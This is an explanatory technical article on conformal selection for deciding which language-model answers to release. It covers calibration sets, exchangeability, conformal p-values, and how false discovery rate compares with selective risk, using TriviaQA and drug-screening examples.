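# Conformal selection with false discovery rate control for language-model answers

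## Releasing some answers and withholding others

Conformal selection is a statistical method for deciding which of a language model's answers to release for use and which to withhold, either to discard them or to have a human check them. It compares each new answer with earlier answers already labeled correct or wrong, which lets it keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those released, below a limit the user sets in advance. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that provide error guarantees for the output of any predictive model, regardless of how the model works.

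Suppose a model has answered 500 trivia questions, some of them wrongly, and nobody has time to check every answer. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses batches of this size from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with reference answers. One of the paper's models, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-chat, correctly named The Undertones as Feargal Sharkey's band. It also answered that a Scrabble set has two E tiles, when it has twelve. Both answers are short and plain, and a reader who does not know the facts cannot tell from the wording which one to trust.

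### The parts of the problem

The *prompt* is the input, here a single question, and the *finished answer* is the complete text that the model returns. The *confidence score* is any number meant to be higher when an answer is more likely correct. It could be the model's own rating of its answer, or a measure of how well several answers to the same question agree. Gui and colleagues trained a small second model to predict correctness from both kinds of signal and used its output as the score.

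The *correctness rule* is the test the user sets for labeling an answer correct or wrong against a reference. For TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how long a sequence of words two texts share. Five answers from Gui and colleagues show the rule and the score side by side.

| Question, shortened | Reference | Model's answer | Label | Confidence score |
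|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the Hastings and Herald aircraft | Handley-Page | de Havilland | wrong | 0.083 |
| Number of E tiles in Scrabble | 12 | 2 | wrong | 0.190 |
| Club where Sally Bowles works in *Cabaret* | KitKat | Kit Kat Klub | wrong | 0.505 |
| What an orrery is a model of | The Solar System | Solar system | correct | 0.814 |
| Feargal Sharkey's band until 1983 | The Undertones | The Undertones | correct | 0.938 |

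The method put the cut-off at 0.388 in this run, so it released the last three answers and withheld the first two. A human marker would probably have accepted "Kit Kat Klub", but the rule rejected it because "KitKat" is one word and matches none of the answer's three words. Releasing it therefore counts as an error, since "wrong" always means wrong under the chosen rule.

The *calibration set* consists of *n* labelled prompt-answer pairs that were not used to train the score. The *new batch* consists of *m* prompts (500 in the example) with answers and scores but no labels. The *target α* is the error level that the user sets in advance, say 0.05 or 0.10.

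### Why a raw score is not a probability

A user could do without the calibration set if the model were well calibrated, so that a score of 0.95 meant a 95% chance of being correct. The user could then release every answer that scores 0.95 or more and expect at most 5% of them to be wrong. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is right on about 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. Gui and colleagues tried this shortcut with the probability that the model itself gave to its answer being true, and the error rate exceeded the target.

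More recent models have the same problem, to very different degrees. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 also rated most of its answers at 90 or above. Those answers averaged 94.5, and 95% of them were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, so the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably narrower than it looks. Still, a user who applied a cut-off of 90 to both models would get rather different error rates.

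A single correction for each model would also be inadequate. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the size and direction of the error depended on the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not know. The error also depends on language. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.56 when models state their confidence in words or numbers, and 0.43 when researchers read it from output token probabilities. In English, the two kinds of score were about equally good.

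One explanation is that stated confidence is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which is different from how often the model is right.

Labelled examples let the user interpret scores whose scale is unreliable. If a new answer scores 98, the user counts how many wrong answers in the calibration set scored 98 or more. The fewer there are, the stronger the evidence that a score of 98 indicates a correct answer for this model on these questions. The count depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score would not change it. The method doesn't require retraining the model or looking inside it, so it works just as well on a model that the user can reach only through a company's interface.

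The labels cannot correct a score that ranks answers in the wrong order. For example, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in which six models inferred authors' ages from their writing, reports that for five of the models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. With such a score, many wrong calibration answers score as high as any new answer. Conformal selection will then release very few answers, unless errors are so rare that even an arbitrary selection would meet the target.

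### Exchangeability

Counting past errors is informative only if the past cases resemble the new ones. Formally, the calibration cases and the new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and we write the confidence score for each answer on a card. We shuffle the cards, turn 99 face up and leave the last one face down. The 99 cards represent the calibration set, and the last represents the new case. If no two scores are equal, the hidden score is equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest, so the chance that it is among the top five is exactly 5 in 100. This is true whether the scores are good or useless, and whatever their distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) states more generally that once the unordered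 collection of values is known, their order "is simply a random shuffle".

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left, but they are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. A company's cases are likewise exchangeable if it labels a random sample of this month's questions and applies the method to the rest. They are not exchangeable if it labels English trivia and then applies the method to medical questions in Hausa, or if it labels only the questions its staff found easy to check, because the labeled questions then differ systematically from the rest.

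### Testing 500 answers at once

The card game is a simple statistical test. A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a default claim that stands unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the hidden card came from the same shuffled pack as the others. The *p-value* is a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the data would be surprising under the null hypothesis. For the hidden card, it is the card's rank from the top divided by 100, so the third-highest score gives 0.03. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a value of *t* or less is at most *t*. If we reject the null hypothesis whenever a valid p-value is 0.05 or less, a true null hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of being rejected. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

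Conformal selection runs one test for each answer in the new batch. The null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong, and rejecting it means releasing the answer. An answer is withheld unless its score clearly stands out from those of wrong calibration answers. Many withheld answers will be correct, since failing to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Textbook hypotheses concern a fixed quantity, such as the average effect of a drug, whereas this one concerns the outcome of a single random case. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) calls this a random hypothesis. The p-value needs a matching definition, but the logic is the same as in the card game.

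Testing many answers, each at the 5% level, limits how often a wrong answer is released, but the people who rely on the released answers care about what fraction of them are wrong. Say 200 of the 500 answers are wrong. On average, up to 10 of these will pass the test. If 190 correct answers also pass, 5% of the released answers are wrong, which may be acceptable. If the score is weak and only 10 correct answers pass, half of the released answers are wrong.

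Jin and Candès saw how large the difference can be in data on drug candidates, where only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. They first built ordinary conformal prediction sets, which contain the true label (active or inactive) for 90% of all molecules, and picked the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the picks were inactive. The 90% coverage still held because it is an average over all molecules, and most of the sets contained both labels, so they had to include the true one.

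A very strict remedy is to aim for no wrong releases. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the error level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/500, or 0.0001. A p-value based on ranks among *n* calibration answers cannot fall below 1/(*n* + 1), so the user would need about 10,000 labelled answers to release even one new answer. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that such strictness is often unnecessary and proposed limiting the expected proportion of errors among the rejected hypotheses instead. Conformal selection makes its final decision with their procedure, which sets the p-value cut-off from the whole batch.

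### Where the method comes from

One use Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind was screening chemicals for new drugs, where some false leads are tolerable but too many would burden the confirmatory stage. Their proof covered independent tests, but conformal p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same calibration set. An unlucky calibration set shifts them all together. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) ranked new data points against a clean reference sample to find outliers. They proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence.

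Outlier detection tests whether a fully observed data point fits in with the rest. Jin and Candès developed conformal selection in its present form by turning to outcomes that nobody has observed yet, such as whether an applicant will prove qualified or whether a molecule binds to its target. Gui and colleagues then applied it to language models, where the unobserved outcome is whether a finished answer passes the correctness rule. Later work has applied the method to other kinds of model output, and *SafeImpute* (2026) uses it on the values that a model fills in for gaps in clinical records.

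Two other conformal guarantees for language models already existed, and both change what the user receives. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples answers to a prompt until the set contains at least one acceptable answer with high probability. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) deletes the least certain claims from an answer until what remains is correct with a chosen probability, so a reply about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace might name only the state of Kentucky instead of a particular farm. Conformal selection leaves the answer as the model wrote it and decides only whether to release it. Some prompts therefore get no answer, where the other methods would have offered a candidate set or a shortened answer. But the guarantee for a candidate set doesn't identify which answer is correct, so the user may have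 to work that out. When Gui and colleagues ran the sampling method on a TriviaQA question about the name of a brothel in a musical, it returned the correct answer, "chicken ranch", together with three variants of "Miss Mona's".

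## False discovery rate, selective risk and other ways to count wrong releases

A 5% limit on the false discovery rate means that the fraction of released answers that are wrong, averaged over batches, is at most 5%, but the chance that a particular released answer is wrong can be well above or below 5%. Several other measures of wrong releases are in use, and which one suits an application depends mostly on who is harmed by an error.

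### Four measures

The method releases *R* answers from a batch of *m*, and *V* of the released answers are wrong. The operator (whoever runs the method) can see *R* but not *V*.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | *V* / max(*R*, 1) | Share of wrong answers among those released in one batch |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)] | Average of that share over batches |
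| Selective risk | E[*V*] / E[*R*] | Expected wrong releases divided by expected releases |
| Joint error | E[*V*] / *m* | Probability that an answer is both released and wrong |

E stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions, each with a new calibration set and a new batch. An operator who labels one calibration set and keeps it for a year may therefore see a long-run average somewhat above or below the FDR, depending on that set.

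The max(*R*, 1) in the first two formulas avoids division by zero and makes the FDP 0 when the method releases nothing. Benjamini and Hochberg chose this value because there can be no false rejections when there are no rejections. Much of the disagreement over the FDR comes from this choice.

Selective risk comes from selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the field to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between error and rejection, and credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with defining selective risk as the error among accepted inputs. Statisticians call the same ratio the marginal FDR. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, call it the selection-conditioned error rate, and note that it is undefined for a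 method that never releases anything. Their version averages over calibration sets. *COIN* (2025) instead requires that, for the single cut-off the operator uses, the error rate among released answers stay below the target with high confidence, such as 99%.

The joint error equals the selective risk multiplied by the release rate, the share of all answers that the method releases. If it releases 10% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, the joint error is 2%. A small joint error can mean that the released answers are reliable or that the method releases few answers.

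### Where the measures disagree

Suppose that every batch contains 500 answers, and consider three patterns of release.

| Case | Releases | FDR | Selective risk | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Half the batches release 90 answers, 18 of them wrong; half release 10, none wrong | 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| (b) | Half the batches release 90 answers, none wrong; half release 10, 4 of them wrong | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
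| (c) | Nine batches in ten release nothing; the tenth releases 5 answers, all wrong | 10% | 100% | 0.1% |

In case (a), the FDP is 20% in the large releases and 0% in the small ones, so the FDR is 10%. The selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers. An average batch releases 50 answers and 9 of them are wrong, so the selective risk is 18%. In case (b), the FDPs are 0% and 40%, so the FDR is 20%, but only 2 of the 50 answers in an average release are wrong, so the selective risk is 4%. In case (c), the FDP is 100% in one batch out of ten and 0% in the rest. The FDR is therefore 10%, but the selective risk is 100% because every released answer is wrong.

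The FDR gives every batch equal weight, whereas the selective risk gives every released answer equal weight. The exact relation is

selective risk = FDR + Cov(FDP, *R*) / E[*R*].

The covariance is positive when larger releases tend to contain a larger share of errors, as in case (a), where it adds 8 percentage points. In case (b), the errors fall in the small releases, so the covariance subtracts 16 points.

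Weighting batches equally makes sense if each batch is used as a unit. *Model-agnostic Selective Labeling with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal selection to decide which of a model's labels to keep in a dataset and which items to send to human annotators. If a firm prepares one such dataset per client, an FDR of 10% means that, on average across clients, 10% of the model's labels in a dataset are wrong, though a particular client may get a higher share. If the firm instead pays compensation for each wrong label, its bill depends on the total number of errors, and the selective risk is the expected number of errors per label delivered.

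The selective risk is the chance that a released answer is wrong, for a user who has only that answer and knows nothing about its batch. In case (a), 90% of released answers come from the large releases, where 20% are wrong, so most users get an answer from the worse group. The FDR would be the right figure for someone who picked a batch at random and then picked one released answer from it, with an empty batch counted as no error, but few users are in that position.

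The joint error suits an operator who can tolerate a fixed number of mistakes. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend a measure of this type for that purpose, in a form that also accounts for how severe each error is. A 2% limit on a batch of 500 permits ten wrong releases on average, however many answers the method releases. The joint error is therefore the same whether ten errors occur among 400 released answers, which may be acceptable, or among 20, which probably is not.

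### A batch of one answer

A chatbot usually has to decide about one answer at a time. With *m* = 1, the FDP is 1 if the method releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The FDR is the average FDP, so it equals the joint error, the probability that the answer is both released and wrong. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, make this point about the false coverage rate, the equivalent of the FDR for prediction sets, and conclude that with a single test case that rate does not address selection.

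A method can then meet the limit even if half of the answers it releases are wrong. As an extreme example, suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong and that the confidence score is unrelated to correctness. In the version of conformal selection that Gui and colleagues use, the p-value of a new answer is roughly the share of all calibration answers that are both wrong and at least as confident as the new one. With a large calibration set, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. At a target of 5%, the method releases an answer if its p-value is 0.05 or less, which happens one time in ten. The joint error is 5%, as promised, but half of the released answers are wrong. Jin and Candès prove that, for any score, the chance that an answer is wrong and has a p-value of α or less is at most α.

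If the operator collects 500 answers before deciding, the same useless score does much less damage. On average half of any release will be wrong, so an FDR of at most 5% means that the method can release answers from at most one batch in ten. Releasing nothing most of the time is the right response to an uninformative score. When the method does release answers, half of them are still wrong on average, so the selective risk remains 50%.

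### Why coverage is not enough

The same gap between joint error and selective risk explains the earlier HIV example, in which most of the molecules that Jin and Candès picked were inactive despite 90% coverage. Their dataset holds 41,127 molecules, about 3% of them active. They trained a small neural network on 60% of the data, calibrated on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%, about 8,200 molecules. They picked a molecule if its prediction set contained only the label "active". All the other prediction sets contained both labels.

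A set of this form misses the true label only if it contains "active" alone and the molecule is inactive, so the misses are exactly the wrong picks. A 90% coverage guarantee therefore limits the joint error to 10%. For 8,200 molecules, that limit allows about 820 wrong picks, while the test data contain only about 250 active molecules. With 820 wrong picks, about three-quarters of the picks would be wrong even if the network found every active molecule. In the test, about 80% of the picks were wrong.

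Raising the coverage to 99% reduces the allowance to about 80 wrong picks, which is still large compared with the number of active molecules the network could find. More than 35% of the picks were wrong. An operator could raise the coverage further, but the guarantee does not indicate which level would bring the share of wrong picks below, say, 10%. That depends on how rare active molecules are and how well the network recognizes them.

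Conformal selection lets the user directly set a target for the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selections that are wrong. At a target of 10%, it picked about 26 molecules per run, and the FDR averaged 9.6% over 100 random splits of the data. At a target of 20%, it picked about 64, with an FDR of 19.6%. It found only 8% of the active molecules at the 10% target and 17% at the 20% target.

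The gap is much narrower for a language model that is usually right. If the method releases 80% of the answers and the joint error is 5%, then 6.25% of the released answers are wrong. Coverage is most misleading on tasks where the model rarely answers correctly.

### The dispute over empty batches

Benjamini and Hochberg considered the ratio E[*V*] / E[*R*] in 1995 and rejected it. They objected that when every null hypothesis is true, which here means that every answer is wrong, every release is an error. *V* then equals *R*, and the ratio is 1 however rarely the method releases anything, so no procedure can hold it at 10%. In the same situation, the FDR equals the probability of releasing at least one answer from a batch, which a procedure can limit. They also considered adding 1 to the ratio's denominator, but called this "a somewhat artificial solution". Averaging the FDP only over batches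 with at least one release would not help either, since that average is also 1 when every answer is wrong.

Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, accepted the arithmetic and drew the opposite conclusion. If every hypothesis is true, every discovery is false, and an error rate of 100% is the correct description. The FDR is lower only because it averages in the batches without any discoveries, which Storey considered to be of no interest. The effect is easy to see if we write the FDR as a product:

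FDR = P(*R* > 0) × E[FDP | *R* > 0].

Storey called the second factor the positive false discovery rate. If a method releases something in only half of all batches, an FDR of 10% corresponds to a positive FDR of 20%. Storey cites a 1998 paper in which Weller, Song and colleagues confused the two rates.

Storey did not advocate the ratio of expectations, though. He granted that it is simple but objected that it does not capture how *V* and *R* behave together. A selective risk of 18% could come from case (a), where some releases are much worse than others, or from batches that each release 50 answers with 9 wrong. The positive FDR is 10% in case (a) and 18% for the identical batches. But Storey also conceded that no procedure can guarantee a limit on the positive FDR in advance, so anyone who wants such a guarantee has to use the ordinary FDR.

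Gui and colleagues cite both papers in support of using the FDR for language models. Benjamini and Hochberg's argument supports that choice, but Storey's is weaker support because his complaint that empty batches lower the ordinary FDR also applies to conformal selection.

The useless score from the previous example causes a milder form of the difficulty in the all-wrong case. This matters because hardly any model that people would want to use is wrong about everything, and the calibration labels would reveal one that was. With half of the answers wrong and a score unrelated to correctness, any rule that ever releases an answer has a selective risk of 50%. A finite calibration set will occasionally make this score look good by luck, so a rule that releases answers when the calibration results look good will occasionally release some here. Therefore, no rule can guarantee a selective risk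 of, say, 10% for every model and every score unless it never releases anything. Controlling the FDR avoids this problem because rare releases add little to it.

A limit on selective risk therefore needs either an additional assumption or a weaker guarantee. A later section compares the procedures that provide such a limit. Wang and colleagues, for example, start from a cut-off that is already known to be safe or has been certified using separate labelled data. They also show why the problem is hardest when few answers are released. Suppose a method's expected number of wrong releases per question exceeds α times the release rate by a small amount β. Its selective risk then exceeds α by β divided by the release rate. With β = 0.005, the excess is 1 percentage point if the method releases half of its answers and 25 points if it releases 2%.

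The case for accepting these complications is that many people read a language model's answers one at a time. When a doctor reads a released report, the days on which the system released none don't make that report more reliable. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) targets the error rate among accepted answers for this kind of use.

Batches are also often arbitrary. A service may process its questions hourly or daily for reasons unrelated to their content. Suppose the operator in case (a) keeps every decision the same but combines each large release with a small one for reporting. Each combined batch has 100 released answers, 18 of them wrong, and the FDR rises from 10% to 18%. If the operator instead treats every question as its own batch, the FDR falls to 1.8%. The selective risk is 18% throughout, because users receive the same answers.

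Meeting one limit does not imply meeting the other, since case (a) satisfies a 10% limit on the FDR but not on the selective risk, and case (b) does the reverse. Jin and Ren similarly prove for prediction sets that coverage that holds on average over the selected cases does not necessarily limit the expected share of misses in a batch. They also give a stronger condition that does limit this share. For answers, this condition requires the error rate to stay below α separately among batches that release one answer, among those that release two, and so on. Within each group *R* is constant, so weighting by batch and weighting by answer give the same result.

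### Why large batches bring the measures together

Consider a fixed cut-off and independent answers, with a release rate of *r*. Storey proved that the positive FDR is then equal to the ratio of expectations, and that both equal the probability that a released answer is wrong. The only remaining difference between the FDR and the selective risk comes from empty batches. The chance that a batch of *m* answers is empty is (1 − *r*)^*m*, so

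FDR = selective risk × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*].

With a release rate of 10% and a selective risk of 20%, the FDR is 2% for a single answer, 13% for a batch of 10, and 19.9% for a batch of 50. For a batch of 500, the difference between FDR and selective risk is negligible. A batch of that size releases 50 answers on average, as in case (a), but the number will rarely fall below 35 or rise above 65 by chance alone. Swings between 10 and 90 would have some other cause, such as an unstable cut-off or batches that differ systematically in difficulty.

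The gap between FDR and selective risk depends on the expected number of releases, so it can be wide even for a large batch if the method releases almost nothing. A batch of 500 with a release rate of 0.2% releases one answer on average and none 37% of the time. An FDR of 10% then corresponds to a selective risk of almost 16%.

Conformal selection sets a new cut-off for each batch. Jin and Candès show that, for independent cases and under a mild technical condition, the cut-off converges to a fixed value as the calibration set and the batch both grow. The FDR then converges to the selective risk at that value, which is the share of answers above it that are wrong. The condition rules out situations in which a whole range of cut-offs would meet the target exactly, because the cut-off could then keep moving within that range.

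Dependence between answers slows the convergence. This could matter for a language model that answers several questions about the same document, since one misreading may make all the answers wrong. Storey simulated tests in groups of ten, with a fixed cut-off at which the limiting error rate was 13.7%. With 100 tests, the positive FDR was 14.2% when the tests were independent and 4.1% when they were perfectly correlated within each group. In the correlated case, it reached 13.2% only with 5,000 tests.

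In practice, the marginal FDR is often close to the FDR. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) studies cases that arrive in a stream, and estimates the marginal FDR as the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of discoveries. This estimate closely tracked the FDR in experiments where the share of cases worth selecting ranged from 10% to 80%, including a setting with local dependence.

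## Conformal p-values as evidence that an answer is correct

Conformal selection turns each new answer's confidence score into a p-value before it sets a cut-off for the batch. For language-model answers, Gui and colleagues use the formula

*p* = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high as the new answer) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the size of the whole calibration set, including the correct answers. A small p-value is evidence that the new answer is correct.

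Suppose an operator has labelled 999 answers and found 199 of them wrong. A new answer scores 0.93, and four of the wrong answers score at least that high, so its p-value is (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. Another new answer scores 0.40, and 149 of the wrong answers score at least that high, so its p-value is (1 + 149)/1000 = 0.150.

### What each part of the formula does

The numerator counts only wrong answers because the null hypothesis is that the new answer is wrong. A high-scoring correct calibration answer is no reason to doubt a high-scoring new answer. Counting the correct answers too would still give a valid test, but a weak one. The p-value would then be the new answer's rank among all answers, so only about 5% of new answers could get a p-value of 0.05 or less, even from a model that is right 80% of the time.

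The added one stands for the new answer itself, counted as if it were wrong. Without it, an answer that outscored every wrong calibration answer would have a p-value of 0 and pass any cut-off. This can easily happen by luck. If a model gets everything wrong and the operator has labelled nine answers, a new answer has a one in ten chance of scoring higher than all of them. With the added one, its p-value in that case is 0.1, which matches that chance.

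Dividing by *n* + 1, rather than by the number of wrong answers, makes the p-value an estimate of the fraction of all answers that are both wrong and at least this confident. With a large calibration set, it is close to the joint error of releasing every answer with this score or higher. It is not the probability that the new answer is wrong, which also depends on how many correct answers score this high. In the example, four wrong calibration answers score 0.93 or more. If 80 correct ones do too, about 5% of the answers in that range are wrong. If only six do, 40% are wrong, but the p-value is 0.005 in both cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the next section covers, also takes into account how many new answers score that high.

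Ties matter more for language models than for most predictors, because a model that states its confidence tends to repeat a few round numbers. If the 123 ratings of 90 or more that GPT-5.6-sol gave in Sánchez's test were whole numbers, they took at most eleven values. Gui and colleagues' formula treats every wrong answer that ties with the new answer as if it had scored higher. Suppose 10 of the 199 wrong answers are rated 100, 40 are rated 99, and the new answer is also rated 99. Its p-value is then 51/1000 = 0.051.

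This is safe but somewhat pessimistic, since the new answer is unlikely to be the worst of the tied group. Jin and Candès instead multiply the number of tied answers plus one by a random number between 0 and 1, so the p-value in the example could fall anywhere from 0.010 to 0.051. Gui and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores, which has much the same effect. But two answers with the same score can then get different p-values, and an operator may find it hard to explain why one was released and the other was not. The choice made almost no difference in the simulations in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026), although it could matter more for ratings with only a few values.

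### The general form

Jin and Candès designed their p-value for numerical outcomes. Each case has features *x*, an outcome *y* and a threshold *c*, and the null hypothesis is that *y* is at most *c*. For example, a laboratory may want molecules whose binding affinity to a target exceeds 6. If a model predicts an affinity of 8 for a new molecule, the true affinity will miss this target only if the prediction is at least 2 too high. The laboratory can count how many calibration molecules fell short of their predictions by at least 2. If hardly any did, the new molecule's affinity probably exceeds 6.

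A *nonconformity score* *V*(*x*, *y*) expresses this comparison as a number. Here it is the outcome minus the prediction, so a molecule that falls far short has a very low *V*. If the laboratory knew the new molecule's true affinity, it could compute the *oracle p-value*

*p*\* = (1 + number of calibration cases with *V*ᵢ < *V*(*x*, *y*)) / (*n* + 1),

where *x* and *y* belong to the new molecule. But the true affinity is what the laboratory wants to find out. Jin and Candès replace it with the threshold:

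*p* = (1 + number of calibration cases with *V*ᵢ < *V*(*x*, *c*)) / (*n* + 1).

The substitution is safe if *V* is *monotone*, meaning it never decreases as the outcome increases. When the new molecule fails, its true outcome *y* is at most *c*, so *V*(*x*, *y*) is at most *V*(*x*, *c*). At least as many calibration cases therefore lie below *V*(*x*, *c*) as below *V*(*x*, *y*), so the usable p-value *p* is at least as large as the oracle p-value *p*\* and gives no stronger evidence of success.

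For a language model's answers, let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with *c* = 0. Setting *V* to *y* minus the confidence score works poorly if scores run from 0 to 100, because changing *y* from 0 to 1 then changes *V* by only 1. For example, a correct calibration answer with a score of 90 has *V* = 1 − 90 = −89, and a new answer with a score of 88 has *V*(*x*, 0) = 0 − 88 = −88, so the correct answer would count against the new one.

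Jin and Candès solve this with a *clipped score*, which adds a large constant to *V* for every correct case. Gui and colleagues set the constant to twice the largest possible confidence score, or 200 here. The correct answer with a score of 90 now has *V* = 110, above any value that *V*(*x*, 0) can take. Correct answers can therefore no longer enter the count, and wrong answers keep *V* = −score. A wrong answer has a lower *V* than the new answer exactly when its confidence is higher, so the general formula reduces to the one at the start of this section.

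Any monotone score gives a valid p-value, but including correct cases in the count makes the p-value larger than necessary. *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (2025) recommends clipping because it lets the method use more of the allowed error. When Jin and Candès selected from 30,060 drug-target pairs with measured binding affinities, the clipped score gave a false discovery rate very close to the target. The rate was much lower when they used the plain difference between outcome and prediction as the score, and the method found fewer strong binders.

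The general form is still useful when nobody can label the calibration cases as right or wrong. For example, a clinic might look for new patients whose cholesterol will be higher next month than at their first visit, but have no first-visit measurements for its former patients. It can still compute *V*ᵢ from the former patients' later cholesterol levels, and use each new patient's first measurement as the threshold.

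### Why the p-value is valid for one answer

With one change, the card game from the first section becomes a proof. We take ten answers, nine from the calibration set and one new, and write each answer's score and true label on a card. We lay the cards in a row, with the wrong answers first, from highest score to lowest, and then the correct answers. This is the order of the clipped scores. We assume there are no ties.

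Because the answers are exchangeable, the new card is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. The oracle p-value is the card's position divided by ten, which the operator cannot compute without knowing the new answer's label. If the new answer is wrong, the only cards in front of it are wrong calibration answers with higher scores, so its position is one plus the number of such answers, and the oracle p-value equals the usable one. A new answer can therefore be wrong and have a usable p-value of 0.2 or less only if its card is first or second in the row, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

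The same argument for *n* calibration answers gives

P(*p* ≤ *t* and the answer is wrong) ≤ P(*p*\* ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*.

The first step holds because *p* equals *p*\* whenever the answer is wrong. For other monotone scores, *p* is at least *p*\*, which is enough. The second step holds because *p*\* is equally likely to be 1/(*n* + 1), 2/(*n* + 1) and so on up to 1. Random numbers on the cards can break any ties, and counting every tie against the new answer only makes *p* larger.

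The probability is over the draw of both the calibration set and the new answer, as *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out for the related problem of anomaly detection. For a particular calibration set, the error can exceed *t*. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong and the operator labels only nine. There is a 13% chance that all nine are correct, and then every new answer gets a p-value of 0.1. With that calibration set, 20% of new answers are wrong and have a p-value of 0.1 or less, which is twice the stated limit. Other calibration sets have errors below the limit, and the average stays within it.

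### Joint and conditional validity

Because the hypothesis is itself random, the proof limits the probability that an answer is wrong and also has a small p-value, not the probability that a wrong answer has a small p-value. The second probability is the first divided by the share of answers that are wrong. For example, if 20% of answers are wrong, and 5% of all answers are wrong with a p-value of 0.05 or less, then a wrong answer has a 25% chance of getting a p-value that small.

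The stronger claim fails because the wrong answers are always at the front of the row of cards, so learning that the new answer is wrong makes an early position more likely. With the clipped score, a large calibration set and no ties, the joint probability is almost exactly *t* for any *t* up to the share of wrong answers. The conditional probability is then *t* divided by that share, whether the confidence score is good or bad.

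Jin and Candès give an example with normally distributed data. *X* and *ε* are independent standard normal variables, the outcome is *Y* = −*X* + *ε*, and a case succeeds if *Y* is above 0. Half of all cases fail. The method ranks cases by *X* and prefers high values, although a high *X* makes success less likely. With a very large calibration set, the p-value is Φ(−*X*), the share of cases with a higher *X* than the new one (Φ is the standard normal distribution function). It is 0.05 or less for the 5% of cases with the highest *X*, and nearly all of those fail. The joint probability is

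(1 − 0.95²)/2 = 0.049,

just within the limit of 0.05. Dividing by one half gives a conditional probability of 0.0975, in line with Jin and Candès's statement that it exceeds 0.09.

In this example, Jin and Candès print the nonconformity score as *V* = *y* − *x* in both the preprint and the 2023 journal version. That score would give a p-value of Φ(−*X*/√5), and the conditional probability would be far below 0.05. The stated p-value corresponds to *V* = −*x*, which ignores the outcome and so counts both successful and failed calibration cases. With the clipped score, the joint probability would be 0.05 and the conditional probability 0.10.

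*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* argues that the joint bound is the right notion of validity here, because the proof that the method controls the false discovery rate builds on it. But the joint bound changes what an operator can say about a single answer. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) describes the conformal p-value as a classical p-value for the hypothesis that the calibration scores and the new answer's score, computed as if the answer were wrong, are exchangeable, rather than for the hypothesis that the answer is wrong. A small value is evidence against exchangeability, and through it against the answer being wrong, but a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that only 3% of wrong answers would look this convincing.

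Jin and Candès show that, apart from ties, *p* is the smallest error level at which a one-sided prediction interval excludes the threshold. Using the prediction sets of the previous section to pick every molecule whose 90% set contains only "active" therefore amounts to picking every molecule with a p-value of 0.10 or less. This rule limits only the joint error.

### Ranking only among the wrong answers

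A p-value that is valid conditional on the answer being wrong is also available. The operator discards the correct calibration answers, keeps the *n*₀ wrong ones, and computes

*p*₀ = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high as the new answer) / (*n*₀ + 1).

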